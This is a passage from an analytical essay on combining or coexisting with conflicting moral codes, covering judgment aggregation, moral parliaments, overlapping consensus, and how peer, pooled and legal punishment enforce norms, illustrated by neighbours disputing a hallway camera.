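To show how a policy-maker might find those values, Serramia and colleagues use the 2017 European Values Study, a large survey. They treat a country as ranking religion above permissiveness if most respondents called religion important in their lives. They then consider whether to permit adoption by homosexual couples and divorce when it is justified. The method recommends permitting both in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibiting both in Albania. The score for permitting adoption is 0.56 in Sweden but only 0.07 in the Czech Republic, yet the recommendation is equally definite in both. Serramia and colleagues offer this as an illustration and acknowledge that their approach is inherently utilitarian. The scores summarise public opinion, so the couples who want to adopt get no extra weight for having the most at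 stake.

### Seats in a moral parliament

Another approach keeps the codes whole and divides influence among them. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) is about one person who doesn't know which moral theory is right. She imagines a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her confidence in it, and she does what the parliament would decide. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They say that other methods for handling moral uncertainty correspond to parliaments with different rules.

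The same procedure could be used in the building if each code got seats in proportion to its members. If B held 60 per cent of the seats and A held 40 per cent, a vote without bargaining would give recording a 60 per cent chance. B's delegates could ignore A under ordinary majority rule, but here they would have a reason to bargain. They might settle for recording only at night to avoid a 40 per cent risk of no recording at all.

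The justification doesn't apply here as easily as the procedure does. An uncertain person has reason to listen to her imaginary parliament because she suspects that any of the theories might be right. Ana has no doubts about consent, and the number of people in B gives her no obvious reason to start doubting. Her reason for accepting the result would have to be that it is fair, and the residents could dispute that too, for instance by asking why visitors have no seats.

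### Consistent groups, inconsistent majority

Suppose the residents settle for voting, and a third group, C, has moved in. The three groups are equally large. C thinks cameras are useless, because burglars cover their faces, but agrees with B that people must do whatever prevents harm. A accepts that cameras prevent some harm but denies that preventing harm always creates a duty, since a lack of consent can outweigh it. The residents vote on three statements:

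| | Recording prevents harm | Whatever prevents harm is obligatory | Recording is obligatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | No | No |
| Group B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row is consistent except the last. The building's groups would collectively hold that recording prevents harm and that whatever prevents harm is obligatory, but deny that recording is obligatory. Two groups support each premise, but only B supports both. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. It generalises a puzzle legal scholars had noticed in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant breached it, yet most find the defendant not liable.

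List and Pettit proved that the trouble goes beyond majority voting. They assume at least two people, who judge a set of connected statements: two simple ones, the statement that both are true, and its denial. List (2009), in *The theory of judgment aggregation*, says that the result also holds if the connecting statement is a conditional, such as "if recording prevents harm, it is obligatory". No procedure can then meet all of these conditions:

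- **Universal domain.** The procedure accepts every combination of individual judgments, as long as each person takes a view on every statement, avoids contradiction and accepts what follows from their own views.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- **Systematicity.** The verdict on a statement depends only on how people judged that statement, and the same pattern of support produces the same verdict for every statement.
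- **Collective rationality.** The collective judgments are as complete and consistent as the individual ones.

An example with three groups shows why. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters matters, so two votes out of three must be enough for every statement or for none. If two votes are enough, the table produces a contradiction. If they are too few, the building must side with the lone dissenter on every divided vote. This fails when one group alone accepts the first statement, another alone accepts the second, and the third alone denies that recording is obligatory, because the building would then adopt three opinions that contradict one another.

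A society can avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions, and List and Pettit discuss the drawbacks of each option. One option, convergence, relies on people's views becoming similar enough that the problem does not arise. If a trial convinced C that cameras do deter burglars, C would have to accept a duty to record or abandon its principle. If C accepted the duty, B and C would outvote A, and the majority verdicts would be consistent without anyone having changed their mind about consent.

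The residents could also give one person the authority to decide, perhaps only when the votes contradict each other, but the collective code would then be partly that person's own. Or they could give some statements priority. If they voted only on the two premises and derived the rest, recording would be obligatory even though two of the three groups deny it. If they voted only on the conclusion, nobody would have to record, but the building would have no collective reason to offer B. List and Pettit warn that people will not always agree on which statements should have priority.

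Priority seems the easiest of these to accept, because systematicity is a demanding condition, as List and Pettit grant. The theorem therefore leaves merging codes possible, but with some loss of responsiveness to the members' views. List also shows that majorities can contradict themselves exactly when the agenda includes at least three statements that cannot all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. A single vote on whether the cameras run therefore cannot produce a contradiction, but votes on a whole code can, because its verdicts and reasons have to fit together.

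Separate votes can still come to constrain one another over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. The residents could vote one month to put safety first and the next to put consent first, and only notice the conflict when a visitor objects to being filmed.

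### How strongly each group holds its view

List and Pettit's judgments are yes or no. A's members may consider recording a grave wrong, while B's consider a failure to record a minor lapse, and a vote counts both judgments equally. Letting each group assign scores would capture the difference in severity, but only if the scores mean the same thing in both groups. Suppose A scores recording at −100, B scores it at 10, and both score leaving the camera off at 0. The sum for recording is −90, so the camera stays off. If B's members multiply all their scores by 20, the sum becomes 100 and the camera records, although nobody's convictions have changed.

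*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) has a chapter on comparing what is at stake across moral theories and another on variance voting, which rescales each theory's scores to have the same spread. In the hallway example, this turns both groups' scores into 1 and −1. Neither group can gain by exaggerating, but with only two options the rescaling also removes differences in strength of conviction, so the larger group wins. With more options, rescaled scores can show which compromise each code dislikes least. A code that assigns an infinite loss to recording creates a further problem, because it would outweigh every finite score however few people held it. MacAskill and colleagues discuss such cases as fanaticism.

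Adding up totals and finding the worst-off agent both require comparisons between people, but the Pareto test does not. A parliament can partly avoid these comparisons if its delegates bargain over several issues at once. If A's delegates would give up their position on noise, bicycles and pets to keep the cameras off, B's delegates learn how much cameras matter to A relative to those other issues, without anyone having to put A's and B's convictions on one scale.

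### Society as a patchwork quilt

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, treat disagreement as permanent and object to the search for a single ethics. They reject the assumption that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare society to a quilt, an image borrowed from the philosopher Richard Rorty. The patches are communities with their own norms, and the stitches between them are conventions, courts, legislatures and habits of negotiation.

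On this account, a stable society does not need shared values. People may accept a ruling they dislike because they think the procedure is legitimate, because the state would enforce the ruling, because the whole arrangement suits them, or out of habit.

The paper is mainly about AI systems and builds on the theory of appropriateness that Leibo and others published in 2024. It proposes that these systems should have rich information about their context and keep learning from people's reactions, that communities should be able to adjust the norms their systems follow, and that several overlapping authorities should share control. In the building, A's and B's camera agents would come with different settings. The owners' association and the law would limit what those settings could allow, and neighbours' complaints would gradually change them.

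Leibo and colleagues compare their rejection of convergence to replacing Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which gives a different but equally consistent geometry. The comparison has limits, because measurement can show which geometry fits a given surface. They accept that convergence is also an empirical question, and they think the evidence points to lasting disagreement.

Even if Leibo and colleagues are right, this counts mainly against dialogues meant to end in agreement, since votes and moral parliaments are designed for people who continue to disagree. They also warn that imposing one moral vision can become coercive, because it treats people who don't fit it as illegitimate, and this applies more directly to votes and parliaments. But a vote on hallway cameras need not coerce the losers any more than a court does, and Leibo and colleagues count courts among the stitches. The warning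 becomes more serious the more a collective code covers. A rule about one hallway leaves A's members free to think and say that recording is wrong, whereas a complete official morality would include the judgement that they are mistaken.

### Overlapping consensus

Rawls later developed a position between a single code and a truce. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argued that citizens with incompatible religions and philosophies could support the same basic institutions through an overlapping consensus. They would accept the same political principles, each for moral reasons drawn from their own outlook. These principles cover only the constitution and basic questions of justice. Rawls contrasted this consensus with a *modus vivendi*, an arrangement that each side keeps only as long as the balance of power makes it worthwhile.

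The residents might agree to decide about shared spaces at a meeting of everyone in the building, and not to publish footage of their neighbours. A's members can support this because it respects people's say over what happens to them, and B's members because orderly decisions and discretion keep people safe. If B's members accept the arrangement only because they lack the votes to change it, the building has a *modus vivendi*, which they may abandon once they have enough votes.

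Leibo and colleagues require less than Rawls does, since self-interest, coercion and inertia can all sustain their arrangement. Their conditions are therefore easier to meet when two codes share no principle that would support it. Rawls's version should last better when the number of people who hold each code changes. People who believe there is one moral truth can also join his consensus without giving up that belief.

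### Minorities within a group, and outsiders

Letting each group keep its own moral code can leave some of its members unprotected. Suppose Eva grew up in group B, and her family's agent films her whenever she comes home, as B's code requires. She hates being filmed. She could leave the group, but she might have to give up her home or her parents' goodwill.

Leibo and colleagues can reply that communities may shape their norms only within wider constraints, and that overlapping authorities prevent any one group from having final authority. Eva could then appeal to the owners' association or a court. Leibo and colleagues also accept widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, although they regard these as products of history, not timeless truths. Their reply answers the objection only if some body outside B can overrule B, by a standard that B's members may reject. The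 patchwork therefore still needs some rules that apply to every community.

Merging the codes would not necessarily protect Eva better. If most residents thought that families should film their children for safety, the collective code would include that rule, and she would have no other group to join. Among the Albanian respondents, for example, the 28 per cent who did not consider religion important also judged adoption by homosexual couples negatively on average, so giving their opinions more weight would not have changed the recommendation. Whether or not a society merges its codes, people in Eva's position need protections that a majority cannot remove.

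The visitor raises a different problem. If A's members leave their cameras off and B's members turn theirs on, everyone has followed their own code, but the visitor has still been filmed without consent. In practice, letting the codes differ has given B what it wanted. Leibo and colleagues recognise that norms often affect outsiders, as when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, a social media platform applies its content rules to billions of users, or an indigenous community tries to make developers negotiate under its traditional land rules. They hold that a society often has to manage such claims instead of simply rejecting them.

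They say which kinds of institutions should deal with the claims, but not which claims should win. Technology can narrow the problem a little. B's cameras might cover only their owners' doorsteps, or blur every face until the person agrees. But A's members object to the recording itself, and a camera that films the whole hallway is either on or off when the visitor walks through.

Leibo and colleagues also deny that their position is relativist. They argue that even if norms differ from place to place, researchers can rigorously study which ways of managing conflict work. This is a fair reply to the charge that anything goes, but it doesn't remove the need for a shared value, because people may rank peaceful coexistence itself differently. For example, a resident who believed that recording would save a life might think it worth a quarrel with the neighbours.

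### Which questions need one answer for everyone

Supporters of a collective code can leave some moral questions open, and supporters of the patchwork still need some common rules. The two sides disagree about which questions need one answer for everyone. In the building, some cases are fairly clear. The residents need one answer on whether a camera films the whole hallway, because they cannot both film a visitor and not film him. They also need one answer on who decides. They don't need one on whether recording is *wrong*, since Ana can blame Ben and Carl can praise him under any rule about cameras. The discursive dilemma gives the residents a reason to settle only a few questions collectively, because a few unconnected decisions are much easier to make consistently than a whole code.

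The harder cases depend on the rule for adding questions to the list. If the list includes every question about acts that affect someone outside the group, it could grow almost without limit. B's members will say that every unwatched hallway endangers the whole building, and A's members will say that every recording wrongs a stranger. If the list includes only questions where two practices cannot physically coexist, it stays short but leaves out Eva's complaint, because one family can film its children while another does not. Adding basic protections for individuals would cover her, but A and B may disagree about which protections are basic. A might include freedom from being filmed at home, and B might include safety from burglars. The residents therefore also need a single rule for what belongs on the list, but their moral codes support different rules.

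## Whether peers or an authority can enforce norms in a large society

Any common rule for the hallway, whether the residents voted for it or the legislature imposed it, needs someone to enforce it. In a building of forty flats, the neighbours might manage this themselves because they recognise one another and remember who did what. A familiar argument holds that this stops working as numbers grow, because strangers seldom meet twice and so have no chance to retaliate. On this view, only the law can still deter people.

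### A simulation of strangers

Haghrah and Haghrah (2026), in *Scalability of Morality*, a preprint, turned this argument into a simulation. Each agent has a probability $\mu$ of acting unethically when it meets another agent. It also keeps a blacklist of agents that have wronged it and a whitelist of agents that have treated it well, each with room for about $L$ names. In every round the program pairs agents at random, so nobody has fixed neighbours. An agent's probability then changes as follows:

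$$\mu[k+1] = \mu[k] + 0.1\,\rho[k]\,\mu[k]\,(1-\mu[k])$$

Here $k$ is the round number, and $\rho$ is the agent's current tendency to get worse (if positive) or better (if negative). Encounters raise or lower $\rho$, and the effect fades over the following rounds. The factor $\mu(1-\mu)$ slows the change in agents whose $\mu$ is close to 0 or 1.

The effect of an unethical act depends on whether the victim remembers the offender. For most agents, wronging a victim that has already blacklisted them lowers their $\rho$ by 0.6, which represents retaliation or exclusion. This would reduce a $\mu$ of 0.30 to about 0.29 in the next round. For seven-eighths of the agents, wronging a stranger raises $\rho$ by up to 0.2 when the society's average $\mu$ is below a threshold and lowers it by up to 0.2 when the average is above it. The victim's $\rho$ changes by the same amount, so agents cheated by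 strangers become readier to cheat. The remaining eighth of the agents are more restrained.

In a population of $N$ agents, the chance of meeting someone on a list of $L$ names is roughly $L/N$. With $L = 20$, this is 40 per cent among 50 agents and 2 per cent among 1,000. Haghrah and Haghrah varied the population from 10 to 1,000 and ran each size 20 times, for 20,000 rounds. The average probability of an unethical act was about 0.33 to 0.36 in populations of up to 50 and rose above 0.60 at 1,000. With longer lists, the rise occurred at larger population sizes, but the probability was still near 0.60 in the largest population when lists could hold 50 names.

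In another simulation, a society grew from 50 agents to 1,000 and then shrank again. Under the standard settings, misconduct was slightly higher on the way down than on the way up. It was slightly lower on the way down when local penalties were harsher or the program mainly removed the worst offenders. The difference was small and its direction depended on the settings, so the abstract's reference to the "irreversible nature of moral decay" overstates the result.

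### How much the settings matter

In another set of runs, Haghrah and Haghrah disturbed the society by making about half the agents much more likely to misbehave, and then observed where the average settled. They changed two settings together, namely the threshold at which strangers' reactions turn from encouraging misconduct to discouraging it, and how sharply they turn:

| Threshold | Sharpness | Average probability of an unethical act in the long run |
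|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | about 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | about 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | about 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 3.0 | about 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 4.0 | about 0.60 |

The long-run average is always 0.10 to 0.12 below the threshold. The amount of misconduct in this model therefore depends heavily on a threshold that the modellers chose, and the paper does not link that threshold to an actual society.

The main result also has a problem. The paper's basic settings put the threshold at 0.5. Once the average passes that, every reaction either pushes agents towards ethical conduct or has no effect, so the average should not settle above 0.5. The reported figure of more than 0.60 must come from other settings or from something in the program that the paper doesn't describe. The direction of the result is easier to trust, because retaliation is the strongest deterrent in the model and becomes rarer as the population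 grows.

The simulation is weaker evidence about law. Haghrah and Haghrah conclude that central law cannot make up for the loss of peer sanctions, but their model includes law only as part of the general reaction to misconduct between strangers. No run compares societies with and without a court, or with strict and lax laws. Their conclusion that law is too minimal to replace morality is therefore an assumption of the model.

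Agents in the model also cannot tell one another whom they distrust. If every agent has a full blacklist of 20 names, each agent is on 20 lists on average, whether the society has 50 members or 1,000. But in a society of 1,000, an agent's next partner is unlikely to be one of those who blacklisted it. A public register of complaints could warn that partner without any central power to punish, as customer ratings warn buyers about online sellers.

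A register works only if its users agree on what belongs in it. Haghrah and Haghrah's agents all classify acts the same way, but A and B would compile different registers. A's register would warn people about Ben's camera, and B's members might read the same entry as a recommendation. As the society grew, it would then need Hadfield and Weingast's public rulings before it needed police.

### Punishing people who do not punish

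In the simulation, agents retaliate automatically and lose nothing by it. Real punishment burdens the punisher, as in Hadfield and Weingast's boycott, so each resident of a large building may leave it to the others. Economists call someone who behaves well but leaves punishment to others a second-order free-rider. If there are enough of them, cheating becomes worthwhile again.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that metanorms could solve this problem. A metanorm requires people to punish anyone who fails to punish a breach. Ana would shun Ben for recording visitors and would also shun Dora for not shunning him, which gives Dora a selfish reason to shun Ben too. In Axelrod's simulations, agents differed in how readily they broke a norm and how readily they punished, and successful combinations spread. Adding the metanorm helped establish the norm.

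In *Establishing norms with metanorms in distributed computational systems*, Mahmoud, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) ran Axelrod's model for much longer and studied how norms can collapse. One general reason is that when everyone obeys, nobody has to punish, so agents who are willing to punish do no better than those who aren't. Unwilling agents can then become common by chance without anyone noticing, and the next agent to break the norm goes unpunished. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that experiencing norm collapse can lead a society to set up a central authority.

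Mahmoud and colleagues also object to Axelrod's assumptions that agents know about every violation and punishment, and that they can copy strategies that would be private in reality. In their model, agents learn from their own experience instead, and an agent can punish a non-punisher only if it saw the original offence.

This second change is realistic, but it makes metanorms depend on scale. If each resident independently sees one recording in ten, Ana and Dora will both see a given recording only one time in a hundred, and Ana must also notice that Dora did nothing about it. People see more and talk more in a small building, but in a large one most failures to punish will go unnoticed.

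Metanorms also work for any norm, good or bad. B's members could shun anyone who fails to blame a resident for leaving the camera off. If A and B each had a metanorm, Dora would lose friends whatever she did, and the pressure would force her to choose a side without settling the matter.

### Paying for punishment in advance

Neighbours could also agree to pay into a common fund to hire someone to punish. Researchers call this pool punishment, in contrast to peer punishment. *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons* (Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues, 2010) compared the two in an evolutionary model where people copy whatever earns the most.

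In the model, small groups from a larger population can join a common project. The main numerical example uses groups of five from a population of 100, and each participant can contribute 1 unit. The model triples every contribution and divides it among the other four players, so contributors get nothing back from their own contribution. Each participant gains 2 units if everyone contributes and 0 if nobody does. A player who stays out earns a safe 1 unit.

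A peer punisher contributes and then pays 0.7 for each free-rider in the group to take 0.7 from them. A supporter of the fund contributes and also pays 0.7 into the fund beforehand, whether or not anyone misbehaves, and each free-rider then loses 0.7 for every supporter in the group. The results depend on whether contributors who do not help to punish receive the same fine as free-riders:

| Punishment available | Non-punishers go free | Non-punishers pay the fine too |
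|---|---|---|
| Common fund | Little cooperation | Supporters of the fund take over |
| Peer punishment | Peer punishers prevail | Peer punishers prevail |
| Both | Peer punishers prevail | Supporters of the fund take over |

The fund does better than peer punishment in the right-hand column because people can see who supports it. When everyone contributes to the project, no one can tell a willing peer punisher from someone who would never punish. But people can see at once who has not paid into the fund, even if there has been no offence for years. The fund therefore prevents the unnoticed loss of punishers that threatens peer enforcement.

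This stability reduces earnings. If everyone supports the fund, each person earns 1.3 units instead of 2, because they must pay for it even when there is nobody to punish. Sigmund and colleagues describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

Neither kind of punishment becomes established in the model unless people can stay out of the project. When free-riding is common, many people do better by staying out. After they have left, contributors have a chance to start again and punishers can spread among them. If participation is compulsory, free-riders take over for good. This seriously limits how well the model applies to the hallway, because residents cannot get home without passing the camera. Sigmund and colleagues also don't say how people set up a fund or who controls the person it pays, and their players never punish the innocent.

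*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model's predictions with people in groups of five. Players could contribute €0.50 to a project or stay out and collect €0.40. Peer punishers paid €0.50 to take €1.00 from a free-rider. Players could also pay €0.50 in advance towards what the experimenters called the police, and each free-rider then lost €1.00 for every person who had paid. After the tenth of 25 rounds, contributors who did not punish could also be fined in the same way.

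Eight groups could use both the police and peer punishment. In 87.5 per cent of their last ten rounds, a majority paid for the police, and at most two players used peer punishment in any round. Before the tenth round, players used the police slightly more than peer punishment, although the model predicts the opposite. In the six groups that had only the police, average earnings fell by about a third when the fine for non-payers began.

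The experimenters designed the punishing organisation and decided that non-payers would be fined, although Traulsen and colleagues describe the players as having built it up democratically. Under that rule, a player whose four companions all paid would save €0.50 by refusing but lose €4.00. Refusing cost more than it saved even if only one other player paid. The experiment is convincing evidence that such an arrangement sustains itself, but weaker evidence that people would want one. Traulsen and colleagues note that the groups would have earned more by abandoning the police in favour of peer punishment.

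### How people give someone the power to punish

People can also create an authority without a designer's help. In *Building the Leviathan*, Gross, Méder and colleagues (2016) let participants transfer their power to punish to other members of their group. Groups whose members all kept this power failed to overcome free-riding, but voluntary transfers enabled groups to sustain cooperation. Those who cooperated but did not punish gave their power to those willing to use it. In the hallway, Dora does not have to confront Ben herself if she can give her power to punish to a neighbour who will.

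In *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015) found something similar without any formal transfer. Group members tacitly left the punishing to whoever could do it most effectively, even if that person lost money by it. Both experiments suggest that central enforcement can develop from peer enforcement without a state imposing it.

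Central punishment also reduces the punishment of people who cooperate. Fischer, Grechenig and Meier (2016), in *Monopolizing Sanctioning Power under Noise Eliminates Perverse Punishment*, varied how accurately participants could see what others had contributed, and found that only peer punishers often targeted cooperators. When information was moderately unreliable, peer punishment escalated and wasted a lot of money, although it also sustained cooperation for longer. In the hallway, a neighbour who cannot tell whether a visitor agreed to the recording may well blame the wrong resident, who may then retaliate. Giving one person the sole power to punish would prevent such a feud but, on this evidence, would not necessarily make the residents behave better.

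An authority's ability to enforce norms may depend heavily on how it is chosen. *Centralized sanctioning and legitimate authority promote cooperation in humans* (Baldassarri and Grossman, 2011) describes a game in which 1,543 Ugandan farmers from 50 producer cooperatives could each keep money or contribute it to a common pot. One monitor had the power to punish. Some groups elected their monitor, and others got one by lottery. The farmers responded more cooperatively to elected monitors, which Baldassarri and Grossman interpret as an effect of legitimacy. A follow-up article, *The Impact of Elections on Cooperation* (Grossman and Baldassarri, 2012), again reports larger contributions under elected leaders.

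This is among the most useful evidence on central enforcement, because the participants belonged to real organisations and knew one another outside the game. However, they were not choosing between moral codes, since the farmers could disagree about how much to give but none believed that contributing was wrong. If B's members elected an inspector for the hallway, A's members might see her as the winning side's agent, and the election would then add less to her authority.

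A laboratory experiment in *The Hard Problem of Cooperation* (Eriksson and Strimling, 2012) sorted people by how they had behaved in an earlier game, so that some groups consisted entirely of uncooperative players. Rules with monitoring and severe punishments made even these groups contribute when the experimenters imposed them, but the institution failed when the uncooperative players could vote on the rules.

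The results from Uganda are compatible with this. The farmers voted on who should punish but did not design the system of punishment. They had already joined a cooperative, so they were probably more willing to work together than Eriksson and Strimling's uncooperative groups. An election seems to strengthen an authority that most people want to succeed, but it cannot make an uncooperative group want to cooperate.

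The effect of punishment also depends on what the authority gains from it. *Punishment*, a 2019 review, describes an experiment in Liberia by Beekman and colleagues in which punishment by leaders promoted cooperation when the leaders received a flat fee, but not when they profited from each punishment. If the building's inspector kept the fines she collected, residents could reasonably suspect her of looking for recordings, or inventing them, to raise her income.

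### From groups of five to a city

None of these experiments tests a large society. Traulsen and colleagues' groups had five members, and the Ugandan study had about 31 participants per cooperative. Of the sources here, only Haghrah and Haghrah's simulation varies population size up to 1,000, and it has no separate authority. The evidence that peer enforcement weakens with size therefore comes from different settings than the evidence that central enforcement works. Nobody has shown in a single study that central enforcement begins to do better at the size where peer enforcement fails.

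A larger society probably helps a common fund by spreading its expenses over more households. An inspector paid 1,000 credits a week costs each household 25 credits in a building of 40 households and 1 credit in a building of 1,000, if one inspector can cover either building. The high cost of stability in the small experiments may therefore not carry over to a city. But an inspector in a larger society also has more to watch, and her capacity to watch it does not grow.

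The group that decides on punishment also has to match the scale of the problem. *Punishment institutions selected and sustained through voting and learning* finds that people can adopt costly punishment by voting and learning, but that punishment institutions may not survive if the scale of the decision differs from the scale of the public good. If each floor of the building voted separately on whether to pay for an inspector who protected all the floors, each would have a reason to let the others pay. A vote by the whole building would remove that reason, but it would also put A and B in the same electorate.

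### When residents will not report a breach

Inspectors cannot see everything, so they have to rely on tips from other people. According to 2014 figures from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, tips led to the initial detection of 42.2 per cent of frauds, while law enforcement detected only 2.2 per cent. *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws* (Acemoglu and Jackson, 2017) quotes these figures and models what happens to a law when people stop giving tips.

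Each agent chooses a level of some behaviour between 0 and 1, and then meets a partner at random. In the hallway, 0 could mean that a resident's camera never records and 1 that it records everyone. Agent $i$ has a preferred level $\theta_i$, but also dislikes differing from the partner. Leaving aside fines and the harm that other people's behaviour causes, the payoff is

$$-a(B_i-\theta_i)^2-(1-a)(B_i-B_m)^2$$

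where $B_i$ is the agent's actual behaviour, $B_m$ is the partner's, and $a$ is the weight on the agent's own preference. Without a law, each agent chooses a mixture of the preferred level and the average preferred level $\bar\theta$, namely $a\theta_i+(1-a)\bar\theta$. What Acemoglu and Jackson call a social norm is the pattern of behaviour that people expect from others, so it need not involve any moral judgment.

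The law sets a maximum, the legal limit $L$. Officials have a fixed probability of seeing what happens between two partners. If they don't see it, an agent can still report a partner who exceeds the limit, but only if the agent has obeyed the law, since an investigation would otherwise expose both of them. A caught offender pays a fine and has to come down to the limit. Reporting therefore brings the partner's behaviour closer to that of a law-abiding agent and reduces any harm it does.

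If the fine is high enough, everyone obeys. With a lower fine, the same law can have very different results, depending on what people expect others to do. If everyone else obeys, an offender's partner is sure to report the offence, so obeying is the best choice. But if many others break the law, many partners cannot report anything, and breaking it becomes safer for everyone.

Tougher policies can also have mixed effects. A slightly higher fine reduces the number of offenders, but those who remain go further beyond the limit. They get their way only when they meet another offender, and the higher fine leaves only the more extreme ones. A stricter limit increases the number of offenders if a partner's behaviour does little direct harm. If it does a lot of harm, a stricter limit reduces the number, because people obey to keep the ability to report.

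### A ban that group B rejects

Acemoglu and Jackson study how a law changes norms over time by letting each generation meet the one before it. Suppose everyone in the building belongs to B, the average preferred level of recording is 0.6, and $a$ is 0.1. Without a law, residents record at levels between 0.54 and 0.64. The legislature then suddenly sets the limit at 0.1, close to a ban. Older residents who obeyed the earlier law may keep recording as before and still report newcomers.

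Older residents have no reason to report newcomers. If a resident at 0.58 reported a newcomer at 0.62, he would have to come down to 0.1, and the difference between them would grow from 0.04 to 0.48. Newcomers expect her to keep quiet, so they all ignore the ban. Later, residents who want to record very little begin to obey the ban and report others, but compliance in the building still settles at the lowest level that the law and the fine allow.

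Now suppose the legislature begins with a limit of 0.60. The same older resident would rather have the newcomer at 0.60 than at 0.62, so she would report him for exceeding the limit, which gives him a reason to comply. The next generation grows up with slightly less recording and will enforce a slightly lower limit. Acemoglu and Jackson prove that a series of small enough steps can reach the strict limit with everyone obeying throughout. Their example is smoking rules, which first covered places like cinemas and restaurants and later private offices, and changed what people thought normal along the way.

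The proof covers only societies where officials catch few offenders and people care far more about matching their partners than about their own preferences. Acemoglu and Jackson mention a case outside these limits. Federal civil rights laws conflicted sharply with prevailing norms in the American South, yet enforcing them changed both behaviour and norms. A law that conflicts with local norms can therefore succeed if officials can and will enforce it without much local help.

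The condition about matching matters even more for the hallway. B's members record because they think they have a duty to, not just to fit in with the neighbours. The weight on their own view may therefore be high, and the proof does not show that gradual limits would persuade them. A slow reduction might work on residents who record out of habit but have little effect on the convinced members of B.

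In a mixed building, A's members want the ban enforced. If officials notice a share $p$ of recordings and a share $w$ of neighbours would report what they see, a recording seen by one random neighbour leads to a fine with probability $p+(1-p)w$. If $p$ is 5 per cent, the risk is also 5 per cent in a building where only B's members live, because nobody reports. It rises to 43 per cent if A's members make up 40 per cent of the residents and always report. In this calculation, the risk depends less on overall approval of the ban than on whether people who approve of it can see the recordings.

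Acemoglu and Jackson's model also predicts that more people break the law when they mostly meet others like themselves, because offenders are less likely to meet someone who will report them. Ben is more likely to be reported for a camera in the shared hallway, where A's members pass, than for one inside his flat, where most of his guests belong to B.

The calculation assumes that people lose nothing by reporting. B's members might stop speaking to Ana if she reported Ben, but Acemoglu and Jackson do not model such retaliation. They do consider a fixed cost of reporting, which means that nobody reports conduct just beyond the legal limit. The neighbours might then report a camera that films everyone all day but tolerate one that switches on for ten minutes when a parcel arrives. The rule enforced in practice would be looser than the statute, though no official had decided to relax it.

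*Laws and Norms*, by Bénabou and Tirole (2025), examines another way law depends on people's beliefs. People learn about a society's values from its laws, and this is sometimes a reason for weaker penalties. A heavy fine for recording could lead residents to conclude that hardly anyone respects privacy unless forced to, which would make respecting it seem less normal.

An unpopular ban can also weaken laws that everyone supports. In an extension of Acemoglu and Jackson's model with two laws, breaking either one prevents an agent from reporting breaches of the other. A moderate second law increases obedience to the first, since people want to remain able to report, but a very strict one reduces it by turning many people into offenders who cannot report. Suppose Carl's camera catches a burglar while the ban on recording is in force. Both groups want burglars punished, but Carl cannot hand over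 the footage without proving that he broke the law himself. Officials could promise not to prosecute residents who bring in evidence of a more serious crime. Such an amnesty greatly increases reporting in the model, but it would also give every member of B a lawful-sounding reason to leave the hallway camera on.

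## Whether different moral codes can last side by side

A ban can change what B's members do with their cameras without changing what they think is right. Whether both moral codes last depends more on how the people who hold them interact than on the ban. One code may displace the other, until every resident records or nobody does. Both codes may persist in separate groups, for example if A's members live on the lower floors, B's live on the upper floors, and the two rarely meet. Or both may persist among people who mix, as when Ana and Ben live next door, collect each other's parcels and still disagree.

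A survey that counted how many residents held each code would not show whether people with different codes lived in separate groups or among each other. The difference matters because separate groups seldom have to settle anything between them, whereas neighbours who share a hallway, like Ana and Ben, do.

### A matching game

Suppose residents meet in pairs, and each gains 1 credit if the other holds the same code and nothing otherwise. For example, two residents who agree about recording can look after each other's flats without arguing over the camera. A's members make up 20 per cent of a large building and B's members make up the rest. If everyone meets at random, a member of A gains 0.2 credits per encounter on average and a member of B gains 0.8, so anyone in A would do better by switching to B's code.

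Now suppose that both groups reserve a share $r$ of their encounters for their own members, perhaps through family visits, and that the remaining encounters are random. A member of A who keeps her code matches in all the reserved encounters and in 20 per cent of the others. If she adopted B's code but went on seeing the same people, she would match only the members of B whom she met by chance. Keeping her code therefore pays better when

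$$r + 0.2(1-r) > 0.8(1-r)$$

This simplifies to $1.6r > 0.6$, or $r > 0.375$, so more than 37.5 per cent of her encounters must be reserved for her own group.

| Share of encounters reserved | Member of A keeps her code | She switches but sees the same people | Member of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 37.5% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 60% | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.92 |

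At the threshold, half of her encounters are with people who share her code. For a minority of size $m$, the required share is $(1-2m)/(2-2m)$. It falls to about 17 per cent for a minority of 40 per cent, and it never exceeds 50 per cent, however small the minority is.

Members of B still earn more than members of A whenever some encounters are random. This matters if people copy whoever earns the most, as they do in Sigmund and colleagues' model of punishment. At 60 per cent, a member of A who switched alone to get B's 0.92 credits would drop to 0.32, because her family and friends would still belong to A. She would gain only if her reserved encounters changed too, or if the others in A also switched. Whether a minority lasts therefore depends on how its members decide whether to switch, as well as on whom they meet.

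The game omits moral conviction. If a member of A values living by her own code at 0.3 credits per encounter, the threshold falls to about 19 per cent. If she values it at more than 0.6, she keeps her code even when all encounters are random. The game also omits sanctions. If every member of B she met took 0.5 credits from her for holding the wrong code, the threshold would rise to 50 per cent. It would return to 37.5 per cent if A's members took the same amount from anyone who left the group.

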